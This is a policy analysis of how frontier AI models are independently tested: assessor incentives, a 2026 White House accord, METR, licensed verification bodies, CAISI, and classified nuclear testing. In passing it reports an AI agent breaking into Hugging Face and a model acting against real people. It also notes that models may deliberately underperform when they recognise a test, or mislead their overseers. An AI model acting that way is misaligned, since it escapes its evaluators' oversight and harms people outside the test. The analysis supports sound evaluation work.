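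This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effects and limits of having a third party assign assessors to developers. Suppose a developer pays an assessor $500,000 a year, of which $100,000 is profit. If the developer stays happy, the assessor can expect four more years of work, worth $400,000 in profit. The assessor has just found a serious flaw and can report it plainly or play it down.

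If the developer chooses its own assessor, the assessor might have a 90% chance of keeping a $400,000 contract after a soft report and a 50% chance after a frank one. Being frank would then cost the assessor an expected $160,000. If being caught writing a soft report would cost it $1 million in lost business, the soft report is still more profitable when the chance of being caught is below 16%.

If a third party assigns the work, and the assessor's chance of getting the next assignment does not depend on the report's findings, the assessor gains nothing by playing down a flaw. Even a tiny risk of exposure then makes it better to report the flaw plainly.

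Third-party assignment does not prevent laziness, however. An assessor that could save $150,000 by skipping the slow, expert part of the testing would still profit from doing so whenever the chance of being caught was below 15%. If another team rechecks 20% of assessments and always catches bad work, cheating costs the assessor $200,000 on average, which is enough to deter both the soft report and the skipped tests. If the rechecks catch only half of the bad work, the average cost falls to $100,000, which deters neither. Third-party assignment is therefore most useful where rechecks are unreliable, as is likely in AI.

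### Auditors under the White House accord

The largest developers have now agreed to outside audits or evaluations. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

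On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that by 31 December each company would hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then, according to CNA (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

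This arrangement does badly on the four questions. The developer hires the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it. The accord calls for the auditor to examine whether the controls work, but leaves the scope open. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and there is no agreed date for publication. Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would presumably check, and it writes those standards itself.

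In *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about qualifications, but the objection is sound.

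The accord may still benefit the company's own management. An auditor who knows the company well can find problems that outsiders would miss, and directors who have received a written warning cannot easily claim ignorance later. But the public would have to take the results on trust.

### Non-profits that accept free access

METR does much better on the question of payment. It is funded mainly by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This rule is sensible, because rich employees could otherwise fund METR when their employers may not. Even with this rule, METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

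METR accepts a lot of free tokens (the small pieces of text by which developers meter use of their models) from developers, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Adan and colleagues would count this free use as partial control, because a provider can withdraw its credits, whereas a philanthropic grant stays with the evaluator for the funded period.

With $71 million, METR could presumably buy much of this computing itself, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, internal documents or interviews with staff. Refusing the tokens would barely reduce METR's dependence on developers for that access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power, with no uniform rules to protect outside evaluators.

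In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the need for good working relationships with the companies shaped the project. It offered participants a "silent exit option" and set itself a relatively high bar for contesting the cuts they requested. The public version omits some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. However, METR sent the companies the near-final draft only to notify them, not to seek their approval.

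The same limits applied to a later, larger review. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026, but Anthropic's redactions restricted what METR could publish about how fast the company's progress was accelerating, as Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR still published its main estimate and its criticisms. METR is financially independent, chooses its own methods and can publish unwelcome conclusions, but developers decide what it sees and have a say in which details it publishes.

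In an earlier case, the non-profit research group Epoch AI did much worse. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that an agreement barred Epoch from revealing this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI used the test to advertise o3, which solved 25.2% of the problems when no earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions beforehand, though it had verbally promised not to train on them. Most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness. There is no evidence that the score was false, but readers could not take OpenAI's connection to the test into account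 when they judged it.

### Staff who move between developers and testers

A body that refuses developers' money can still have personal ties to them. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and other staff come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Critics see this as a sign that METR is part of the industry it assesses.

A ban on hiring former developer employees would probably harm METR's competence more than it would help its independence. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working for a developer. Former insiders also know which questions to ask. METR has had trouble hiring enough researchers even with plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

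Former colleagues may also share assumptions. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that evaluators and developers' staff move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk, so they may overlook the same things. They suggest professional rules on neutrality and endorse a proposal to bar people from assessing a company in which they or their close family hold shares. A rule about shares is easier to enforce than one about opinions. An assessor who hopes to join a developer next year also has a reason to be lenient now. A waiting period before taking such a job would help, but it would be a heavy burden in a field with only a few hundred full-time specialists.

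Contact with outside evaluators can also cause trouble for developers' staff. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but evaluators rely on what employees tell them, so a contract that protects only evaluators may not achieve much.

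### Independent verification organisations

Many US lawmakers now favour independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether AI systems meet set criteria. A licence can show that an IVO is competent and had no obvious conflicts of interest when it applied. It does not stop developers from choosing the most lenient IVO, as banks did with rating agencies.

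Kalkar and colleagues would therefore separate licensing from payment. An oversight body would license IVOs and inspect their work. A separately governed administrator would collect compulsory fees from developers, much as in the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, and would assign and pay the IVOs. A developer could object to an assignment if the IVO had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. IVOs would also be barred from selling advice to the companies they assess, since a developer could reward a lenient report with a consulting contract just as well as with a renewed audit.

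Under their plan, the IVO would also write down its questions and the evidence it needs before testing starts, and an arbiter would settle disputes about access. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. The developer and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

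Of the schemes for private assessors, this is the best answer to the four questions and the furthest from existing practice. Kalkar and colleagues concede that most of the necessary bodies do not exist yet. IVOs would compete for assignments by submitting plans and prices, which could lead to cheap, skimpy audits like those in Gujarat unless the administrator scrutinised quality closely. All four authors work for organisations in or close to the evaluation business, so they too have an interest in its growth.

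### CAISSI and the White House

Public funding frees a tester from developers but gives the government the same four kinds of control over it. CAISI had difficulties with most of them in 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News. METR raised seven times CAISI's budget in six months. The government hired a new CAISI director in April and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

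CAISSI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The evidence for its informal reporting to the White House is thinner, because it comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics worry that the administration could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that CAISSI might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. The administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, so a report that a leading American model was unsafe would embarrass both the administration and the developer. Public funding would not then protect the tester from the developer's influence, because that influence would come through the White House.

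Political pressure could also work in the opposite direction, with an administration asking for harsh findings about a company it dislikes. Without published results, other experts would struggle to detect either kind of distortion.

One argument for working more closely with the president's staff is that it could give CAISSI, a tiny agency, more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning sent straight to the White House may also lead to faster action than a report on a website, and an agency with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence to lose. But CAISSI's budget had not grown by early November. The need for support also doesn't explain why CAISSI stopped publishing, since it could brief the White House and still publish a version of its findings without the sensitive details.

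UK AISI is formally not much better protected from political pressure. It also sits inside a government department, and ministers could presumably cut its budget or discourage it from publishing. Its larger budget and habit of publishing give it more independence in practice, but a new government could change that habit. UK AISI also helps fund METR, which earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office. METR has many other sources of income, so it is hard for any single government to put pressure on it.

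### Remedies in law

Several American laws and bills now address outside assessment. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of them as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What developers must do | Provision that affects independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers need a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier developers |
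| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nothing; assessment is voluntary | A state agency designates IVOs that can show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nothing; the state is running a pilot with up to five IVOs | Companies that pass get support for their case in civil lawsuits |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill introduced in December 2025 | Nothing; the licence is voluntary | The state can revoke the licence of an IVO that loses its independence |
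| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISSI licenses the IVOs, and nobody can sue them except for wilful misconduct |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers need an assessment twice a year | The Commerce Department licenses the IVOs |

Illinois goes furthest among the measures already in force, because it requires companies to have an audit and requires the auditor to be financially independent of them. It is hard to see how an auditor can be financially independent of a company that pays its fee, so much will depend on how the state interprets that requirement. None of the provisions compared has a third party assign the assessor, although that was a central part of the reform in Gujarat.

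Some provisions could give assessors more reason to be lenient. Connecticut offers a benefit in court to companies that pass an assessment, so a favourable report is worth more to them. The Great American AI Act would shield assessors from most lawsuits. An assessor that played down a flaw could still lose business, but it would be less likely to have to pay damages as well. The shield has a reasonable purpose, since developers could otherwise threaten to sue assessors over adverse reports. A narrower version could block claims by the companies being assessed but still allow claims by people harmed by a careless assessment.

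Both federal measures would also have CAISSI or its parent department license private assessors. An administration that can remove CAISSI's director could then influence which assessors get a licence, so even organisations that take no public money would have a reason to please the White House.

Older laws suggest ways to reduce that risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises financial auditors, is a non-profit outside the civil service. Compulsory fees from companies pay for it, and the securities regulator approves its budget, so it does not need a yearly grant from Congress. The board can punish poor audits, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to do poor ones. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the regulator testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the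 2002 reform left this out.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, appointed by either the regulator or the firm. A similar power would suit the rare case in which a government tester doubts a developer's account and lacks the staff to investigate. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and the agency decides whether the drug is safe. A similar fee could multiply CAISI's budget without giving developers any choice of tester. An agency can also come to depend on the companies that pay it, so Congress would need to set the fee in law and make it payable whatever the result.

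Congress could protect CAISSI's director by setting a fixed term and limiting the grounds for dismissal. To restore CAISSI's published reports, Congress could require it to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date and send any classified details to the relevant committees. Publishing the summaries would cost very little, and if CAISSI missed a date, Congress would know at once that something had gone wrong. A fee would not protect the director or restore the reports, and neither would simply making CAISSI permanent, as Anthropic and OpenAI want.

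## How tests are divided among public, non-profit and commercial testers

Independent testing takes time and money, and some tests need independence more than others. Little harm follows if a developer grades its own model a bit generously on school mathematics. But the public should not have to take the developer's word on whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Governments therefore have to decide which tests to run themselves, which to give to non-profits or firms, and which to leave to the developer.

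*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from industries where auditors already check risky or complicated products. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

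Every audit can be split into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can take on each step. For instance, a public agency might write the tasks for an AI model and judge the results, while a private firm does the weeks of testing in between.

### A three-step rule

The rule starts with how critical a test is. A test is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, experts do not yet understand the risk, checking the developer's claims is expensive, or the tester has to handle sensitive information. Critical tests should go to a public body or to private experts it appoints.

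The next step is to ask who already has the staff, skills and access for the test, or could acquire them. Public bodies are slow to expand, so private testers will get through a large number of tests more efficiently if none involves sensitive information. The last step is to pick a tester who fits both answers. A developer should choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test follows a standard procedure.

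Stein and colleagues found cybersecurity at American nuclear plants to be one of the most critical cases. They scored it high on harm because an accident could be catastrophic, and high on sensitivity because auditors handle restricted information. They scored the cost of verification as medium because auditors rely on inspections and simulations. Uncertainty was also medium, based on the technical standards, which run to more than 2,000 pages. Fewer than half of the standards are still in development. A few companies dominate the industry, so a government agency can keep up with the audits. Heavy news coverage also makes it easier for an agency to get money for staff.

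In practice, public bodies judge the evidence at these plants and collect it alongside the plants' own employees. At the other extreme, radio devices do little harm, and there are too many for an agency to examine each one. Private auditors therefore collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. There are few frontier developers, so the number of such tests should be manageable. Private auditors under public oversight could do most checks of a company's governance and security. They could also run standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of graded questions or tasks.

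They also suggest that a public testing team might include senior people from the developer. These people would help the team understand the model, but they should have no vote on the findings, for the same reasons that outside testing is necessary.

### How far the rule can be trusted

Stein and colleagues studied only nine cases. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing in critical, concentrated industries, but acknowledge that they did not establish that criticality is the cause or measure whether any of the audits worked. They assume that an audit works well if the auditor suits the conditions.

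Finance is a reason to doubt that assumption. Stein and colleagues scored the potential harm from securities as low because they based the score on the closest entry in the British government's register of national risks, a technical failure at a large retail bank. Yet before the 2008 crisis, banks could shop around for favourable ratings. A government that copied the usual arrangement for "low-harm" industries would have repeated that failure.

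The scores for AI also cover a wide range. On a scale from 1 to 3, nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 across all the factors and accounting averaged 1.43. AI averaged between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on the test and on how dangerous AI turns out to be. A government therefore cannot use the rule to determine how critical AI is. The rule is more useful for comparing AI tests, where the differences are often obvious.

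The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat is better evidence than these nine cases for the advice not to let developers choose the testers for critical risks, because it changed how auditors were chosen and paid and then measured the results.

### How many testers a government needs

Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU would need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing if the risks stay high and a few developers dominate.

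One method was to count the public auditors in other industries and scale the numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, then $25 billion a year. The 1,800 or so people who certify and inspect aircraft gave an estimate of 600 to 900 testers, and the 1,200 who review medical devices gave 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity gave the largest estimate, 1,250 to 2,000, but that figure extrapolates from about 40 people in a market worth well under $1 billion. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of testers needed, because if AI sales grew tenfold while the same developers released the same number of models, the estimate would rise tenfold too.

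The other way was to ask 11 people from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it would take to test one model thoroughly within one to three years. They estimated that a simple benchmark would need one to three people for a week. Expert red teaming would need 10 to 100 people for a month, as would each of three other kinds of test: eliciting dangerous abilities and tendencies with extra tools, studying how people use the model, and studying its effects on society.

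Together, those four would take 40 to 400 person-months for each model. At ten major models a year, that is roughly 30 to 330 full-time staff, not counting those who judge the evidence or manage the project. "Hundreds" is therefore plausible but towards the top of the range, and the number depends on how many models warrant all four.

UK AISI is the closest to this scale, with more than 100 technical staff. The EU unit responsible for evaluating models is much smaller, with 36 staff according to a July report by Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

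### Work that every domain shares

A government needs fewer people if its testers do not all repeat the same groundwork. The EU's contracts show roughly how much groundwork there is. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids, through its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, for help with testing in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. All five contracts list much the same tasks. Contractors hold workshops to model the risk, write private tests for the Commission, adapt public ones, draw up a standard procedure and reporting template, run red teaming or uplift studies on request, and brief officials on new developments.

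Some of this work is largely the same across subjects. Testers in different subjects can share one access agreement, which sets out which versions of a model they get, for how long and who may see the results. They can also share one secure computing system to hold an unreleased model and the dangerous answers it produces. Much of the elicitation work can be reused, because the same scaffolding is often useful in both chemistry and cybersecurity. One team of safeguard testers can look for universal jailbreaks for all the subjects.

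Shared software lets one tester run another's tests. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, call this portability and give UK AISI's Inspect and METR's Task Standard as early examples. They want a standing EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep common standards up to date, including rules on sample sizes and statistical tests. They cite one case in which the same model's results on a well-known science benchmark varied noticeably over ten runs, so testers who run a benchmark only once could easily mistake noise for progress.

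Other work needs people who know the subject:

- A threat model describes who might do harm, what steps they would have to take and which of those steps a model could make easier.
- The tasks have to resemble those steps closely enough for a high score to mean something, without being dangerous themselves.
- Expert graders judge the answers, because a confident wrong answer about a laboratory procedure looks much like a right one to anyone else.
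- Human baselines show how well people do on the same tasks without the model. A score of 60% is alarming if experts get 55%, and much less so if beginners with a search engine get 65%.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. A safeguard tester who gets an answer past the filters may still need a biologist to judge whether it would help anyone.

Even so, sharing can greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Suppose, for illustration, that the common work takes six people and each domain's own work takes four. Four separate teams covering one domain each would need 40 people, while one organisation covering all four would need 22.

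### One institute, a hub and a buyer

UK AISI keeps most of its testers in-house. Some of its research areas cover particular risks, such as cyber misuse and the use of AI to influence people. Others apply to every risk, such as safeguards and "control", the study of how to oversee a model that may not behave as intended. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which a team working on a single risk would struggle to justify. It still uses outside researchers, and is putting more than £15 million into grants for them.

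The United States has a small centre, CAISI, that draws on larger agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, as chair. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

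Members lend their expertise and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint red teaming. According to NIST, the agreements that developers signed in May also let evaluators from across government join the centre's own tests, and these evaluators regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This arrangement suits a country whose specialists already work in large government laboratories, some on classified subjects.

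The centre is the weak point. Its budget is tiny, and it has had only an acting director since the last one resigned. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, but that role gives it no power to make an Energy Department laboratory put an AI test ahead of its other work, and NIST announced no separate budget for the taskforce. If a developer offers a model for two weeks and the physicist needed for the test is busy, the test may not happen in time.

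The European Commission's AI Office buys much of its testing. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the whole tender at €9.08 million, divided into six contracts. Five cover the risks listed above, and the sixth pays for shared software and computing to test AI agents.

The non-profit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN contract. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add threat modelling, CBRN knowledge and engineering. FAR.AI will also do red teaming under the contract on manipulation. The sociotechnical work went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for developers.

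Buying tests gave the EU access to specialists without years of recruitment, but it did not get much of their time. The budget for CBRN risks was €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Over the project's three years, that is €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that would pay for one or two limited audits of a single company.

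The EU has a legal power that Britain and the United States lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the places it studied, none of which hosts a frontier developer, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the other evaluation bodies in the study can act on what they find.

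On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered independent outside evaluations among other things. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*) or have independent experts do so.

To use that power well, the office needs enough staff of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one. It added 38 staff for enforcement in the summer, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, though not all of them will be testers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford also support its work. This is a decent start, but if the office cannot check its contractors' work, it will end up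 trusting them much as it would otherwise have trusted the developers.

### One roof or many specialists

Putting all testers in one institute avoids duplicating shared work, gives developers a single organisation to deal with, and makes it easier to notice risks that fall between domains. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that experts saw the break-in as an example of both loss of control and a cyberattack.

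It is not obvious who should have tested for that. The EU has separate contracts for cyberattacks and loss of control, so somebody at the AI Office would have to realise that two contractors were each looking at half of the problem. TRAINS might do worse, because none of its member agencies has traditionally worked on loss of control. When NIST set up the taskforce, it named domains that matched what those agencies already did: nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. At UK AISI, by contrast, the cyber testers who saw Mythos 5 take actions against real people and organisations had colleagues in the same institute who study that kind of behaviour.

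The case for specialists is that no institute can employ the best people in every subject. A virologist may not want to become a civil servant, and a testing institute may have only a few weeks of work a year for a nuclear engineer. A specialist organisation can divide its experts' time among several clients. SecureBio, for example, won a contract for biological evaluations from the American centre before it joined the EU project (SecureBio, 2026).

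This reduces duplicated work, which is mostly good, since every extra test also takes up the time of developers' staff. But some duplication is useful. Suppose two teams each have a 70% chance of finding a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 91%. If both use the same supplier's tasks and threat models, they will tend to miss the same things, and that chance could be barely above 70%. Governments that share a supplier should therefore commission some tests from someone else, at least for the worst risks.

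Having one institute also means that one budget cut or one nervous minister can weaken testing in every domain at once. The best arrangement is probably a strong public centre that does the common work and holds and judges all the results, while specialists inside and outside government write and run many of the tests. Britain is closest to this. The United States has the specialists but needs a stronger centre, and the EU needs more staff at the centre and longer, better-funded contracts.

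### Dividing up the tests of a new model

In this example, a developer offers an unreleased model to a government that has a central testing institute, its own nuclear laboratories and some money for contractors. Four tests are planned. The chemistry benchmark is a published set of university-level questions. In the nuclear test, specialists ask the model for help with problems relevant to weapons. In the cyber exercise, the model attacks a simulated company network. In the check for deception, testers look for signs that the model misleads the people overseeing it. The scores below are rough judgements, and the last three columns apply the rule of Stein and colleagues.

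| Test | Possible harm | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Who develops it | Who runs it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry benchmark | Low | Low | Low | Low | Academics or a firm | The developer | A private auditor, with spot checks by the institute |
| Nuclear test | High | Medium | Medium | High | A government laboratory | The laboratory, with the institute's help | The laboratory and the institute |
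| Cyber exercise | High | Medium | High | Medium to high | The institute and a security firm | The firm, under the institute's supervision | The institute |
| Check for deception | High | High | High | Medium | Non-profits and the institute | A non-profit that the institute appoints | The institute |

The chemistry benchmark can stay with the developer because the institute could easily catch cheating. It can rerun part of the benchmark with little effort, and the average over several runs should be close to the developer's figure. Repeating a test is a much weaker check on red teaming. The benchmark's low scores, however, come from the content of its questions, not from the subject. A set of questions about making nerve agents would be much more sensitive and would belong with a government laboratory or a contractor with security clearance.

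Some of the correct answers to the nuclear test may be secret, so a private firm could not lawfully write or grade it on its own. But nuclear scientists are not necessarily good at elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. If they just type in questions and read the replies, they may underestimate the model, so the institute should provide the tools and prompting methods, and the scientists should provide the physics.

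The cyber exercise is the hardest test to assign. The possible harm is severe, which favors a public tester, but many private firms know how to attack a network. Letting the institute appoint one of them is a reasonable compromise, provided the developer has no say in the choice. The institute should also keep control of the network and check for itself that the exercise cannot reach the real internet, as several tests in 2026 did.

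The check for deception is the most uncertain, and no standard test exists. The rule would therefore favour a public tester, but many experienced people work for developers or for small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research. A non-profit that the institute chooses and pays would be independent enough, and its staff could work alongside the institute's so that the government learns to do the test too. The developer would have to explain how it trained the model and give the testers access to some of the model's internals.

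Stein and colleagues' estimates suggest roughly how long these tests would take. The benchmark is a few days' work for a handful of people. If each of the other three tests needs 10 to 100 people for a month, together they need 30 to 300 person-months. A hundred testers, about as many technical staff as UK AISI has, would need between nine days and three months if they did nothing else. The EU's 36 would need between 25 days and more than eight months. With only a week before release, neither group could finish unless it had built most of the tests for earlier models and could reuse them.

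This example exposes one gap in the rule, which treats each test separately even though the check for deception affects how far anyone can trust the other results. A model that deliberately does badly when it recognises a test could get a reassuringly low score in both the nuclear test and the cyber exercise. The institute should see the results on deception before it accepts reassuring results from other testers, and every tester should have to give it full transcripts. Otherwise the security firm might have evidence of deception in its files and not think to report it, because it was hired to look for break-ins.

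## Why national security expertise sits in government

In the example of the four tests, the nuclear one went to a government laboratory because some of the correct answers may be secret. Anthropic made the general argument in its 2024 proposal for third-party testing. Companies and universities can develop the vast majority of tests, but some tests concern classified abilities, which "only certain governments" can evaluate effectively. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

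1. To judge some dangers, a tester has to know about weapons, adversaries or secret operations.
2. Governments classify much of that knowledge or restrict it in other ways.
3. Developers and most non-profits cannot hold it.
4. Government staff, or people with security clearance working under the government's direction, therefore have to run some of the tests.

The first three steps are claims of fact, and they are truer of some weapons than of others. Nuclear weapons are the strongest case.

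### What a tester has to know

Suppose a model gives a confident answer about building a nuclear weapon. A university physicist can check the textbook parts but may not know whether the rest would work, because the people who know learned it inside weapons programmes. The physicist could judge an answer safe when it would save a weapons programme years of work, or flag one that wouldn't work.

Knowledge of adversaries matters because uplift depends on what the user can already do. A foreign programme that had mastered five of the six steps to a weapon would gain nothing from a model that explained those five, but help with the sixth could be decisive. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know which step a programme is missing. They would also want to keep test questions based on that knowledge secret, because the foreign government could infer from them how much the agencies had learned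 about its programme.

Developers accept that they lack some of this knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists intelligence analysis and threat modelling among the skills that governments contribute. Clark told a House committee in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that Anthropic's agreement with NIST gave the company access to specialised government expertise for assessing threats.

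### Restricted Data

US law controls nuclear weapons information more tightly than almost any other kind. *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, an Energy Department booklet, explains that Congress wanted firm government control because these weapons seemed "so uniquely destructive". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 therefore has a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, this category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or moved out of the category.

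The definition of Restricted Data (RD) does not depend on who produced the information. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the Energy Department to classify information that a private company generated without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can do this, in writing, and the department must announce the decision. A developer that tried hard enough to get weapon designs from its own model might therefore end up holding material that the government could classify. This gives developers a legal reason to leave such tests to others.

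In practice the category is narrower than the definition suggests, and a model can discuss much of nuclear science without getting close to classified information. Officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are Restricted Data. They presume that basic physics, chemistry, biology and medicine are unclassified, as are most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something new, they are not allowed to classify it.

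Information about foreign nuclear programmes has its own category, which makes it easier for intelligence agencies to share. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) notes that this information may match American secrets, so the government never declassifies it automatically. A test question about another country's programme could therefore reveal information about American weapons.

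Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, unauthorised publication does not automatically declassify a secret. People with access to Restricted Data must not comment on the accuracy of published material that they suspect contains it, because confirming it could do more damage than the leak. This complicates red teaming, because models learn from public documents, a few of which may contain real secrets mixed with false information. A weapons scientist could tell the two apart but could not lawfully explain the difference to a developer who lacks clearance.

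### Clearances and laboratories

People normally get access to Restricted Data only after investigators report on their character, associations and loyalty, and officials decide that access would not endanger national security. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* applies this rule to both government employees and contractors. If the first investigation raises doubts about someone's loyalty, the Federal Bureau of Investigation conducts a full investigation. A December 2025 law, the U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, also requires a background investigation for staff at weapons laboratories and production plants who work around Restricted Data or may have regular access to places that hold it.

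The people who already meet these conditions mostly work for, or under contract to, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. Its Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories have weapons scientists, secure buildings and large computers. The TRAINS taskforce lets CAISI use this expertise.

Other governments face restrictions too. An American president can authorise sharing Restricted Data with another country only under a formal agreement and after deciding that it will not put security at unreasonable risk. UK AISI and the EU's AI Office therefore cannot get a set of nuclear test questions from the US government just by asking. UK AISI can consult Britain's own weapons scientists, but the AI Office would have to rely on EU member states, of which only France has nuclear weapons.

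The third step of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the law requires a person to have clearance whether their employer is public or private. A developer can employ people with clearance. A non-profit with 20 staff could in principle do so too, but it would also need a secure place to work and an agency willing to sponsor it.

### The NNSA and Claude

The best-documented testing of a commercial model for nuclear risks began in April 2024, when Anthropic partnered with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. Anthropic has described the work that followed but not how much information about weapons the models could provide, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models would have made it any easier to build one.

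The two sides then built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Neither could simply hand its data to the other. NNSA had secrets to protect, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They got around this in stages:

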